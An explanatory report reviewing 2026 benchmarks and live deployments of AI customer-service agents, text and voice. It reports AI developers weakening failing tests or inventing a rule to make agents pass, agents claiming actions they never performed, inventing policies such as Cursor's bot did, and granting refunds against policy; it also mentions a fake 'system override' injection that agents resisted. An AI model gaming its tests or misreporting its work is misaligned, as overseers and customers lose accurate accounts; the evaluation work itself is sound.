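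Twenty-one builds went over budget, and the penalty reduced ten of them from a positive score to zero. One developer submitted its agent even though repeated tests showed it passing 49% of conversations at three times the permitted cost. Underspending was more common. Each developer's agents used, on average, between 38% and 76% of their budgets, compared with 96% for the reference agents, and developers seldom spent the remainder on a stronger model. They also favoured familiar models, and 96% of the agents built in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, ran on an OpenAI model.

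The developers wrote their own practice tests, and some changed the tests to suit the agent. In six runs, all in the coding tool Kimi Code, the developer weakened a failing test instead of correcting the agent's behaviour. In another run, the developer invented a missing rule after failing to find the slide deck that the records cited, then wrote a test for that rule and adjusted the agent until it passed.

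Even tests written in good faith missed many failures. On one shop task, GPT-5.6-sol, the developer, asked the client about two of the 19 facts that only the client could supply, and got both answers. It then fixed an API fault that one of its tests had exposed, and submitted the agent after 18 minutes. The agent passed all ten of GPT-5.6-sol's own tests but only 59.7% of the hidden ones, because its own tests did not cover many branches of the policy. Deployers therefore need to know who wrote the tests when a vendor reports that its agent passed them all.

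### A one-line hint

About 92% of the agents had the same basic design, in which a single model reads the conversation, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. For the telecom company, τ^τ-bench tried giving a developer one line of advice, which was to route requests by intent and review tool calls. Routing by intent means identifying the type of request, then using the instructions and tools for that type. The score rose from 31% to 67%.

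This is probably the study's most direct evidence that design matters, because the advice contained none of the company's rules. But it comes from one company, and the paper does not give the number of builds behind each figure. An AI developer can produce a different agent each time, so some of the 36 points may be due to chance.

The developers did not seem to recognise the design's value on their own. One inherited an agent that already routed by intent, judged this a defect and removed it. None of them ran an inherited agent before rewriting it, so they could not tell which parts worked.

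### What the 82.2% stands for

A benchmark author, working with a model, wrote each reference agent from the correct rules, which the AI developers had to discover. The researchers reported the best version they had measured and call it an oracle reference, meaning a score that someone can reach when they already know the answers. Sierra describes the same result more loosely, as the work of an engineer "with deep context". The 58-point gap therefore combines the difficulty of finding the policy with the difficulty of turning it into a working agent. No human team tried the task with the same records, so it is unknown how well one would do.

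Each AI developer built only one agent per task, because a full set costs around $3,000 with Claude Opus 5. The averages over 53 tasks are fairly steady, but a score for six airline tasks could change noticeably in a second attempt. The researchers work at Sierra and Princeton University, and Sierra benefits commercially from the conclusion that building agents is hard. On the other hand, the invented records are tidier than real ones, because every rule is in a document or known to the client, while real companies also have cases for which nobody has decided a rule yet.

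### One model in different builds

The AI developers and the experts in τ^τ-bench could choose different models, so the gap between their results is not purely due to how they built their agents. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by running every agent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main company is an airline with more than 10,000 documents, only a few of which contain customer-service rules. Six AI developers each built six designs, and every agent handled the same 311 tickets.

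The designs differ in how the model gets policy information. With a search index, software cuts documents into passages and returns the ones that best match a query. With file commands, the model lists folders, searches for words and opens pages itself. In some designs, the developer first rewrites the documents as notes, instructions or a graph of linked facts. The rules changed in five rounds, and the developers had to update their agents each time.

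| How the agent gets the policy | Tickets on new rules | Unchanged rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of linked facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Rewritten notes, file commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Rewritten instructions, no search | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Original documents, file commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Rewritten notes, search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Original documents, search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

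The best and worst designs had pass rates 13 points apart. Replacing the index with file commands raised the pass rate by 9 to 10 points, whether the agent used the original documents or the notes. Devanathan and colleagues think this is because a retrieved passage arrives without the surrounding text. An agent that opens a page can see that it is marked as a draft, which it would miss if it received only three sentences from the middle.

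Rule changes did the most harm to agents that kept the original documents, because the old version of a rule stayed in the files next to the new one. Agents that rewrote their notes replaced the old version. A few outdated versions did little damage, but the harm grew as they accumulated. When an agent had every rule it needed for a ticket, it passed about 70% of the time, but only a third of the time once there were six or more outdated versions.

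Each combination of developer and design had only one build, so a single agent's score could be luck. The averages above are sturdier, since each design handled 1,866 tickets. But the ranking may not carry over to another model. (Some of the authors work at ObserveAI, which sells customer-service AI.)

### Having the rule and still getting it wrong

*Context2Agent Bench* also found that in most failed checks, the agent already had the relevant rule, so most failures can't be explained by a developer never finding the policy. Even with every rule present, agents failed about four in ten of the airline's support tickets. At a smaller invented company, six developers' agents ran on the same model and had nearly every rule, but their pass rates still differed by 20 points.

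The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The airline in this study has between 21 and 32 rules, while the bank in τ^τ-bench has almost 3,000 facts, so there was much less to miss in the airline's case. Once a rule is in the agent, the results depend on how the agent's design makes the model use that rule.

Some simulated customers politely asked for refunds they were not due, for example by asking the agent to waive a 72-hour cancellation rule. Roughly nine in ten agents paid, even when they had been given the rule. Most developers had given the model a payment tool with no conditions and left it to decide who was eligible. Refusing these polite requests took a safeguard built into the agent, and the few agents that refused mostly followed a checklist before paying. Yet no agent paid a $500 credit to a customer whose message contained a fake "system override". That included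 27 agents whose developers had left out the rule against such tricks, so the model's training was enough to stop this cruder attack.

Agents also acted too early. They passed 66% of tickets from plain, cooperative customers, but less than half that share when the customer gave a wrong detail and corrected it in the next message. Many had already issued the payout or closed the ticket by then. Each ticket had only one type of customer, so harder tickets may explain some of the drop. The confirmation rule at τ-bench's airline is meant to prevent such premature actions.

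### Searching a bank's knowledge base

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find and apply policy, using a bank created for the paper and later borrowed by τ^τ-bench. Here the build is given. There are 698 documents and 97 tasks, and each task needs on average about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. Many tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the right page cannot perform the action. Some rules also interact. For example, the bank automatically rejects a higher credit limit while the customer has a pending dispute, so an agent that handles the two requests in the wrong order fails.

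In one study, researchers gave GPT-5.2 the same policy in different ways. At high reasoning effort, it passed about 12% of tasks with the entire knowledge base in its instructions, 25.5% when it could explore the files with commands, and 32.7% when it was given exactly the documents each task required. So a company that puts its whole knowledge base into the prompt because it fits may get a worse agent than one that has the agent search for what it needs.

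Better search would help some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.7% of tasks when given exactly the right documents, the best result in the study, but between 17.8% and 24.7% when it had to search. Better search could therefore raise its score by 15 to 22 points, compared with seven to nine for GPT-5.2. File commands beat an index in this study too, but only by about two points on average, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off did slightly better with one of the indexes. The advantage that Devanathan and colleagues found probably depends on using a model that is good at exploring.

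With file commands, GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long per task, a delay that a customer waiting in a chat would notice.

Scores have risen since. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% on a single attempt and 20.6% on pass^4, which Sierra compares with 25.5% and 9.3% at launch. Sierra says that pass^4 more than doubled, but the launch paper includes a higher pass^4 of 13.4%, which GPT-5.2 achieved with a different search method. GPT-5.5's score is about 50% higher than that. GPT-5.5 could also choose freely among keyword search, search by meaning and file commands, whereas each launch run had only one method, so some of the gain may come from how the agent was built.

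By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best score has roughly doubled in nine months, but the leading agents still fail almost half of the tasks.

### When the policy has no answer

Real policies have gaps, and an agent that meets one should leave the matter open or hand it over to a person. Devanathan and colleagues tested this by deleting two decisive clauses from the smaller company's documents. Pass rates fell by a median of 15 points. One clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, the agents from six of the seven developers failed every ticket on the subject. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note, and assured customers that the requests had reached the right people.

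All of these agents ran on one model, and models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. In its results from October and November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, both at maximum effort. The figure was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. General knowledge questions are very different from questions about refund rules, so these rates do not predict how often an agent will invent a policy. They do suggest that a deployer should test its agent on questions its documents cannot answer, and test it again whenever it changes the model.

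### What better instructions can do

Companies often credit better instructions for an agent's improvement, but few publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the instructions. One much-quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), in which the head of AI at the property website Zillow reports that call success rose from 69% to 95% "after prompt optimization", meaning work on the instructions.

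The figures come from an internal test rather than live customer calls. Zillow calls it its "hardest adversarial benchmark", so it presumably uses deliberately difficult calls. The statement praises a new voice model, GPT-Realtime-2, and The Next Web (2026) reads the 69% as the previous model's score. If that is right, the 26-point gain combines the effects of a better model and better instructions, and the statement does not show how much each contributed. Zillow has not published the test, and OpenAI chose the quotation for a product launch.

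### What it costs to run

A company with a very large number of conversations may not want to run its best model on all of them. The reference agents in τ^τ-bench show the effect of a tighter budget when the agent's builder already knows the rules. The tight budgets are about a twentieth to a tenth of the generous ones.

| Company | Generous budget | Medium | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 94.0% | 83.6% | 74.6% |
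| Shop | 93.3% | 85.8% | 79.8% |
| Telecom | 96.6% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| Whole bank | 69.9% | 49.6% | 41.3% |

The airline agent lost 19 points. The telecom agent lost only two, although its budget shrank by the largest percentage. A careful design can therefore sometimes make up for a much cheaper model, but it could not do so across the whole bank.

Small decisions in the code also affect how much an agent costs to run. Model providers charge less for the beginning of an input if it is identical to one they processed recently. In *Context2Agent Bench*, DeepSeek built an agent whose instructions began with the ticket number, so the input began differently for every ticket and lost the discount. This was one of the main reasons its agent cost $137 to run on the smaller company's tickets, compared with $48 for the one Claude Sonnet 5.5 built.

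An agent that is cheap to build can be expensive to run. At the airline, GPT-6.1 Sol's build cost about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 5.5's. But GPT-6.1 Sol left the original files largely unchanged, so its agents read nearly twice as much text per ticket and cost more than twice as much to run. Rewriting the documents as notes more than halved the running cost and paid for itself after around 80 tickets.

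### Whether a strong model makes the build unimportant

τ^τ-bench partly supports the view that a company can solve this problem by giving the best available model its full policy and a set of tools, whatever the cost. The paper says that without limits on models or budget, this approach makes "a perfectly good agent", and that building is then mostly a matter of writing the prompt.

The evidence supports them for short policies. The reference agents with generous budgets passed 93% to 97% of conversations at the airline, shop and telecom company. The high τ²-bench scores in the previous section also came from models that were given the policy.

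The bank results fit this view less well. Claude Opus 4.5 failed six tasks in ten even when it was given exactly the right documents. That model is about a year old, and newer ones do better even when they have to search for the documents themselves. But the expert-built agent scored 69.9% on the full set of bank tasks, while the top score in the public ranking is 51.3%. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of test conversations may differ and the expert knew the rules in advance. It suggests, though, that when a policy is long and complicated, a good build still improves on what the best models can do alone.

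The results depend more on the assumption that the company can hand over its full policy. The agents that the AI developers built passed one bank conversation in 93 even with the generous budget, because a stronger model cannot apply a rule it was never given. This part of the gap may close quickly if AI developers learn to read all the files and ask the client more questions, since neither requires a better customer-service agent.

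Until then, a good model can probably handle most of the work for a small shop with one current page of refund rules, but it cannot do so for a bank with thousands of rules. Even the shop should build its refund conditions into the payment tool, because many agents had the rule and still paid refunds that broke it.

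## What goes wrong when the agent has to speak and listen

In the tests so far, customers typed their requests, so the agent received an email address exactly as written. On the phone, the agent has to work out what the caller said before it can look anything up. If it gets the address wrong, it never gets to apply the refund rules, even if the company has built them carefully into its tools.

### One email address in two designs

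Suppose Mei Davis, the invented τ-bench customer who wants to return a water bottle, phones the shop instead of typing. The agent must first find her account, so it asks for her email address. She says "mei dot davis eighty-three at example dot com".

A cascaded voice agent runs three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, a language model uses the text to generate a reply or call a tool, and speech synthesis turns the reply into audio. Suppose a caller's email address is mei.davis83@example.com. "Mei" sounds like "May", so the recogniser writes may.davis83@example.com. The language model receives only this text, which looks normal, and enters the address into the lookup tool. The database returns "user not found".

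The agent asks her to spell her first name. She says "M, E, I", but the line is poor and the recogniser writes "N, E, I". The model has two wrong versions of the address from different points in the call, and must combine the correct letters from each. Until it does, it can't open the account to find the order or start the return.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a text step in between. It receives the pauses and tone of voice that a transcript leaves out, which might help it detect that the caller is correcting it. But the database lookup still requires a written name, so the model has to choose between "mei" and "may" when it writes the tool call, and the error enters there. The error is also harder to trace than in a cascaded agent, where an engineer can read the transcript and see that the recogniser changed the name. A speech-to-speech system may also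 supply a transcript, but it is a by-product and may not match what the model acted on.

Small error rates add up in an email address. If an agent gets each character right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets an 11-character name before the @ sign right only about 80% of the time (0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.80).

Some newer systems mix the two designs. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a model that does its own listening and speaking but can hand reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI argues that this avoids the delays of a cascade and keeps timing information that a cascade loses between components. But the voice model still has to pass the address to the text model, and errors can occur at that step.

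### Phone lines, pauses and interruptions

Traditional phone audio has 8,000 samples per second, so it cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" is above that limit, which is one reason people say "s for sugar" on the phone. Mobile connections also lose short stretches of sound.

Phone agents can also get the timing of a reply wrong. A customer in a chat presses a button to send a message, but a phone agent has to judge whether a silence means the caller has finished. Many systems use a small program called a turn detector to decide this. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the detector cuts the caller off if it decides too soon and makes the reply sluggish if it decides too late. The main model can't start work until the detector has decided. If a caller stops halfway through an order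 number to turn over the receipt, the agent may take the first four digits as the whole number.

Callers also notice delays more than people in a chat do. Ten seconds of silence while a model reasons can sound like a dropped call. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, StepAudio 3 Realtime has the top score on spoken reasoning questions, 99.7%, but takes 8.8 seconds to start speaking. Phonic 1 scores 98.9% and takes 0.6 seconds.

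People talk over each other, so an agent should stop when the caller says "no, the other order", keep talking through an "mm-hmm", and ignore "hold on" if the caller says it to a child in the room. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-minute test call about a jigsaw puzzle in which Google's agent made several mistakes of this kind. It began its greeting while the customer was still explaining the problem. Later, when the customer answered a question slightly early, the agent stopped talking and stayed silent for five seconds. When the customer told somebody else "Give me a moment", the agent broke off to reply "Sure, take your time." It correctly kept talking through an "mm-hmm".

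### The same tasks, spoken

τ-Voice takes 278 tasks from τ²-bench, at an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and has the simulated customer speak instead of type. The policies, tools and correct outcomes stay the same. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words and a speech synthesiser reads them out. Ray and colleagues, most of whom work at Sierra, tested speech-to-speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all released between December 2025 and February 2026.

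In the clean condition, callers had American accents, spoke in quiet surroundings and did not interrupt. The realistic condition added background noise, gaps in the audio, a range of accents, coughs, asides and interruptions. Both conditions used telephone compression, so the clean scores already include any harm it does.

| System | Typed | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
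| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google | – | 31% | 26% |

Mishearing probably explains only part of the 34-point gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent in clean audio. GPT-4.1 read perfect text, yet it scored only three points higher overall than xAI's voice agent, and at the telecom company it scored lower, 34% to 58%. GPT-4.1 and the weaker voice agents seem to have lacked time to reason before acting.

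To separate the effects of realistic audio, the researchers added one factor at a time to the shop's 114 tasks.

| Shop tasks | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All together | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the xAI agent's score by 18 points and the Google agent's by only one. Ray and colleagues call accents the most damaging factor on average, but xAI's result accounts for much of that average. Turn-taking did more harm than accents to Google's and OpenAI's agents, lowering their scores by 11 and 14 points respectively.

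Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. A score near 50% on 114 tasks has a standard error of almost five points, so there is little reason to think that interruptions really helped xAI's agent. The total drop from clean to realistic audio is less likely to be due to chance. The researchers ran the shop tasks twice in each of those two conditions, and the drop was statistically significant for all three providers.

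The agents also differed widely in how they handled turn-taking. OpenAI's agent interrupted the caller on 14% of turns, Google's on 21% and xAI's on 84%. OpenAI's always responded when it should have, but it correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, "mm-hmms" and asides. Google's and xAI's ignored more than half of them, but Google's often failed to answer the caller, or to stop talking when the caller interrupted.

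The agent that interrupted most also completed the most tasks overall, but the simulated caller gives way after about a second when the agent talks over it, and it never forgets what it was saying. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated caller is more patient than real people. A real caller whom the agent interrupts on nearly every turn might hang up, which would fail the task.

### Locked out at the first step

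Two people went through 91 failed calls and labelled the first serious mistake in each. Some of the calls came from tasks that text models solved but most voice agents failed even in clean audio. The rest came from tasks that most voice agents solved in clean audio but failed in realistic audio.

| First serious mistake | Failed in clean audio | Failed only in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: faulty reasoning | 13 | 16 |
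| Agent: misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: unresponsive or out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller | 9 | 5 |

Identifying the caller was the main bottleneck in both groups. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and they could do nothing else until they got them right. Better instructions might not have helped, because all the agents were already told to ask for the spelling and to ask again if the lookup failed.

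This is consistent with faulty reasoning being at the top of the table, because an agent can fail at the identification stage of a call by reasoning badly as well as by mishearing. It may hear every letter of a correction and still put the letters into the wrong version of the address.

The invented statements are potentially worse for the customer than failed identification. One agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. A caller who fails identification knows that the problem remains, but this caller would find out only when the parcel went to the old address. A company can catch the mistake by comparing what the agent says it has done with the record of its tool calls, a check that doesn't depend on how well the agent hears.

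In the first group, the simulated caller caused about a fifth of the failures, so the clean scores somewhat understate the agents' performance. But the simulated caller also reads the agent's words as text and so never mishears them, which inflates the scores.

### How far the scores have moved

The March figures went out of date quickly. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Most of the rise came within about two months, when xAI released a model that reasons before it acts.

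Artificial Analysis runs the test itself and got 52.1% for the same xAI model, 15 points lower. It uses its own caller voices, adapted from descriptions that Sierra published, because Sierra keeps the official ones secret. The different voices may account for part of the gap. Either way, scores from the two organisations' lists should not be compared with each other.

Scores rose just as steeply within Artificial Analysis' own results. OpenAI's August 2025 model scored 30.4%. By November 2026, Phonic 1 led with 79.9%, followed by GPT-Live-1 with 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 with 71.6%. The best voice agent is now fairly close to the 85% that text models scored when τ-Voice came out.

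The same list has several models at more than one setting, which gives a rough idea of what reasoning contributes.

| Voice model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 | 59.3% (with Sol, low effort) | 74.5% (with Astra, medium effort) |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 30.8% | 39.8% |

Gemini's score more than doubled with more reasoning. GPT-Live-1 gained 15 points from a stronger text model and more effort, although the same voice model did the listening in both cases (each figure comes from a single trial). GPT-Realtime-2 gained much less, so the benefit isn't automatic. More reasoning didn't make Gemini noticeably slower to start speaking (1.35 seconds instead of 1.18). But this measure stops at the first sound, so an agent that says "let me check that for you" and then works for ten seconds still gets a good time.

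*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an even higher figure, 84.7% for GPT-Live-1, from Sierra's leaderboard in late October. That would equal the original text score, but it may come from a newer version of the test. Version 2.0 has 50 tasks per company and a different simulated caller, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

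Agents score lower on other tests. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five speech-to-speech systems over simulated phone lines on tasks that included banking, insurance and healthcare calls, and guiding a pedestrian through a city. The agents had to look up the rules themselves, and callers gave their credentials aloud. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best, with a success rate of 49%. One system's success rate ranged from 20% to 67% depending on the subject of the call. The systems were from the first half of the year, so the newest ones would probably do better.

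### Testing only the text model in the middle

When a speech-to-speech agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether it misheard or misjudged. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MTVA-Bench*, avoid this problem by removing the audio. They test only the language model in a cascaded agent, giving it the kind of text that a recogniser would produce and grading the text it sends back for speech synthesis. (They work at Smallest AI, which sells voice technology.)

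The test has 490 scenarios in seven languages. In one, a dairy cooperative's agent phones a farmer in Gujarati to ask how much milk she will supply that evening. She has none, because a cow is ill and the vet told her to throw the milk away, but she explains this only if the agent asks. The simulated database records the reason only if the agent enters the right collection centre, shift and category. The agent must also avoid pressing her to supply milk anyway.

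Half the score is for the task and half for the conversation. The second half covers things that matter only in speech. For example, a speech synthesiser reads out whatever it receives, so a reply with bullet points or in the wrong script will sound wrong to the caller.

Six of the seven models that Mishra and colleagues tested were within 6.4 points of each other at choosing the right tool, but overall scores were 24.4 points apart. Most of the difference came from the values the models passed to the tools, the order of their actions, whether they followed the rules and what they told the caller. In the paper's opening example, a caller asks a courier company to move a delivery, and the speech recogniser gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The model picks the correct tool, so a test that checked only the choice of tool would count the call as a success. But the model passes on the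 wrong number, acts before the caller has agreed to the new date, and tells the caller that everything is confirmed even after receiving an error.

Garbled numbers like that one are rare in the test. Only 53 of the 490 scenarios damage the caller's words. In 43, a sentence arrives in pieces. The other ten change a word in the caller's first turn, but never a fact the call depends on. So the models differed this much while working almost entirely from accurate text, and a better speech recogniser would not have closed the gap. τ-Voice similarly found that faulty reasoning caused at least as many failures as mishearing.

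Live calls suggest that the recogniser and the software around the model still matter. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, real people phone two unnamed agents with the same simple request, such as booking a dental check-up, and say which they preferred. ElevenLabs' cascaded agent completed 90.5% of the tasks and Inworld's completed 69.9%. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the text model in July 2026, so the 21-point difference must come from the rest of the build, though the results don't show which part.

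The results don't settle which design is better either. Speech-to-speech models completed between 29.1% and 94.7% of their tasks, and the ElevenLabs cascade, which used a text model from 2025, did better than most of them. People's preferences were a poor guide to success. The agent they liked best completed 74.6% of its tasks, while the one with the highest success rate came ninth in preference. Callers probably also judge other things, perhaps including how human the voice sounds.

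### When the caller interrupts or changes the request

Researchers at Tencent (He et al.) tested what happens when a caller interrupts at a chosen moment. In 40 of their 140 cases, the agent has a list of five items to report, and partway through the caller either asks it to pause or asks a question. The agent has instructions to finish the list afterwards.

| Agent | Went back to the list after a question | Items missing after a question | Items missing after a pause |
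|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 90% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 55% | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 30% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 0% | 80% | 78% |

GPT-Realtime-2 never went back to its list after answering a question, even though it completed about 90% of its tasks in the Arena's live calls. If an agent is listing the conditions of a refund and the caller asks about the second one, the caller may never hear the three that follow. Every agent did answer the question, so the caller might not notice anything wrong.

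Part of the cause is that a voice system sends audio to the phone faster than the phone plays it. When the caller interrupts, the software discards whatever the phone has not played yet. If the model treats everything it sent as heard, it resumes in the wrong place or stops as if it had finished. This probably explains why Gemini resumed 90% of the time after a pause but still left out 43% of the items.

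In other cases, the caller made five requests, then changed, added or withdrew one while the agent was working. On average, agents reported all the required results 80% of the time when the caller changed nothing, and 59% of the time when the caller added a sixth request. When they fell short, they had usually handled the new request and lost an old one. GPT-Live-1 was the best at recovering from interruptions, but when the caller withdrew a request, it failed to drop the result 60% of the time. Grok and Gemini sometimes announced results from tools that were still running, much like the agent in τ-Voice that claimed to have updated an address.

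There were only 20 cases of each kind, so a single case changes a score by five percentage points. The headline result, that no agent completed more than 55% when requests changed, also looks worse than the detailed results. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 75% to 80% for each kind of change, so the 55% apparently counts only the scenarios in which it succeeded at all three. Many of the requests were for a general assistant, such as one in a car, but customers change their minds on support calls too.

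### Who gets served

At the τ-Voice shop, xAI's agent completed 48% of tasks for callers with American accents and 30% for callers with other accents. A company that looked only at its overall success rate could easily miss this difference. If a fifth of its callers had other accents, the overall rate would be about 44%, less than four points below the rate for callers with American accents.

Google's agent had the smallest drop with accented callers, at one point, but completed 44% of their tasks. OpenAI's dropped 11 points and still completed 60%. A company choosing between the three should compare how often each agent succeeds for each group of callers, because an agent that serves everyone equally badly would also have a small drop.

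Ray and colleagues point out that these figures are only indicative. The test was in English only, and the accents came from a speech synthesiser rather than from people. The voices also differed in ways besides accent. The set that Artificial Analysis adapted from Sierra's includes a woman in her eighties, a hurried Senegalese man and a man from Dhaka who sounds far from the phone. Some of the 18 points may therefore reflect age, speed or distance rather than accent. That may not matter much to a company, since its callers include hurried and elderly people too. The newer models' overall scores don't show whether the gap has narrowed or widened.

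If the gap is real, it affects people who may have few alternatives. Customers who find typing hard or can't use the website have more reason to phone, and would lose the most from an agent that can't understand them. Because the agent has to identify callers before helping them, they may not even be able to get a delivery date.

Companies can avoid some of this by not relying on speech for exact details. A caller can type an order number on the phone's keypad or confirm an email address through a link in a text message, and neither method depends on the caller's accent. For details that callers do have to say aloud, Artificial Analysis describes a test called τ-Entity, which has 200 tasks. In each, an agent must collect one name, code, address or similar detail over the phone, and it passes only if it gets the detail exactly right in all three audio conditions.

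Transferring callers to a person after a second failed spelling would also keep them from being locked out completely. But if the agent mishears some accents more often than others, callers with those accents will fail more often and spend more time waiting for a person.

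## What companies' live deployments have shown

Live deployments have no list of correct outcomes to check against, unlike tests in which researchers invent the customers and their requests. Outsiders mostly learn how a deployment went from a tribunal ruling, an apology or an earnings call. Occasionally a company randomly assigns customers to an AI or a person and lets economists see the results, which provides much better evidence.

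### Air Canada's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page stating that the airline gave no reduction after the trip. Moffatt flew, applied within a week and got no refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

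Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and won. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the case as negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed its customer reasonable care, gave inaccurate information without taking that care, and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The order was for 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The $880 in some press reports is the amount Moffatt claimed.)

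Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had, and Moffatt's conversation with it took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A scripted bot with a badly written answer could have produced the same words. That would also fit the airline's reply to Moffatt that it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The case has nevertheless become the standard example of an AI inventing a policy, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still used it that way more than two years after the ruling.

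If the bot was scripted, it probably gave the same wrong answer to everyone who asked, and would have scored perfectly on consistency. Scripted or not, the fault lay in how the chatbot was built, because its answer contradicted the policy page and nobody had caught it. The ruling does not depend on the technology, so it is as relevant to a language model as to a script. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether such terms could protect a company, and that defence remains open.

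### Cursor's login policy

The Cursor case is a clearer example of an invented policy. Cursor is a programming tool made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025, some users found that switching devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" saying this was intended. The email, which eWeek quotes, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Programmers often work on several machines, so this limit would be a problem for them, and the user posted the reply online.

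The policy did not exist, and Sam was an AI. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users were cancelling their subscriptions by the time cofounder Michael Truell apologised. The real cause appears to have been a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which repeats The Register's account, the company fixed the fault, refunded the user who had raised it and began labelling its AI replies.

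Anysphere has not published the bot's instructions or documents, so the exact failure is uncertain. But the bot could hardly have looked up the right answer, since the company was still investigating the bug after the story had spread. Devanathan and colleagues created the same kind of gap by deleting clauses from a company's documents, and most of their agents responded as the bot did. The bot should have passed the question to an engineer, and a rule against stating a policy without a source in the company's documents might have forced it to.

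The invented explanation also hid the bug, because a customer who is told that the logouts are deliberate has no reason to send the details they might have sent after hearing "we don't know."

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, the bank planned to replace 45 of them with a new voice bot on its inbound enquiries line. The bank said the bot was reducing the number of calls that reached staff.

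In the staff's account, given in the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders had to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. The bank told Information Age that its assessment of the 45 roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

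Neither the bank nor the union described a call that the bot handled badly, though people often cite this case as a voice bot that failed. The bank admitted a planning mistake. The union said, more specifically, that management had not allowed for an increase in calls that would last several months. The bot could have worked exactly as the bank claimed while the total number of calls rose by more than the number it handled.

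Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports the bank's claim that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. If a call takes ten minutes, that is about 333 hours of work, or nine full-time staff. The calls would have to last about 50 minutes each to keep 45 people busy. The bank may have had other reasons for cutting 45 jobs, but the drop in calls seems too small to justify it. Even an accurate count of the calls a bot handles without a human therefore doesn't show how many staff a company can do without.

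### Klarna's claims and its change of course

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has published more figures about its support agent than most deployers. The agent runs on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI published the agent's first-month results in 2024. According to those results, the agent held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time staff. Customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes instead of eleven.

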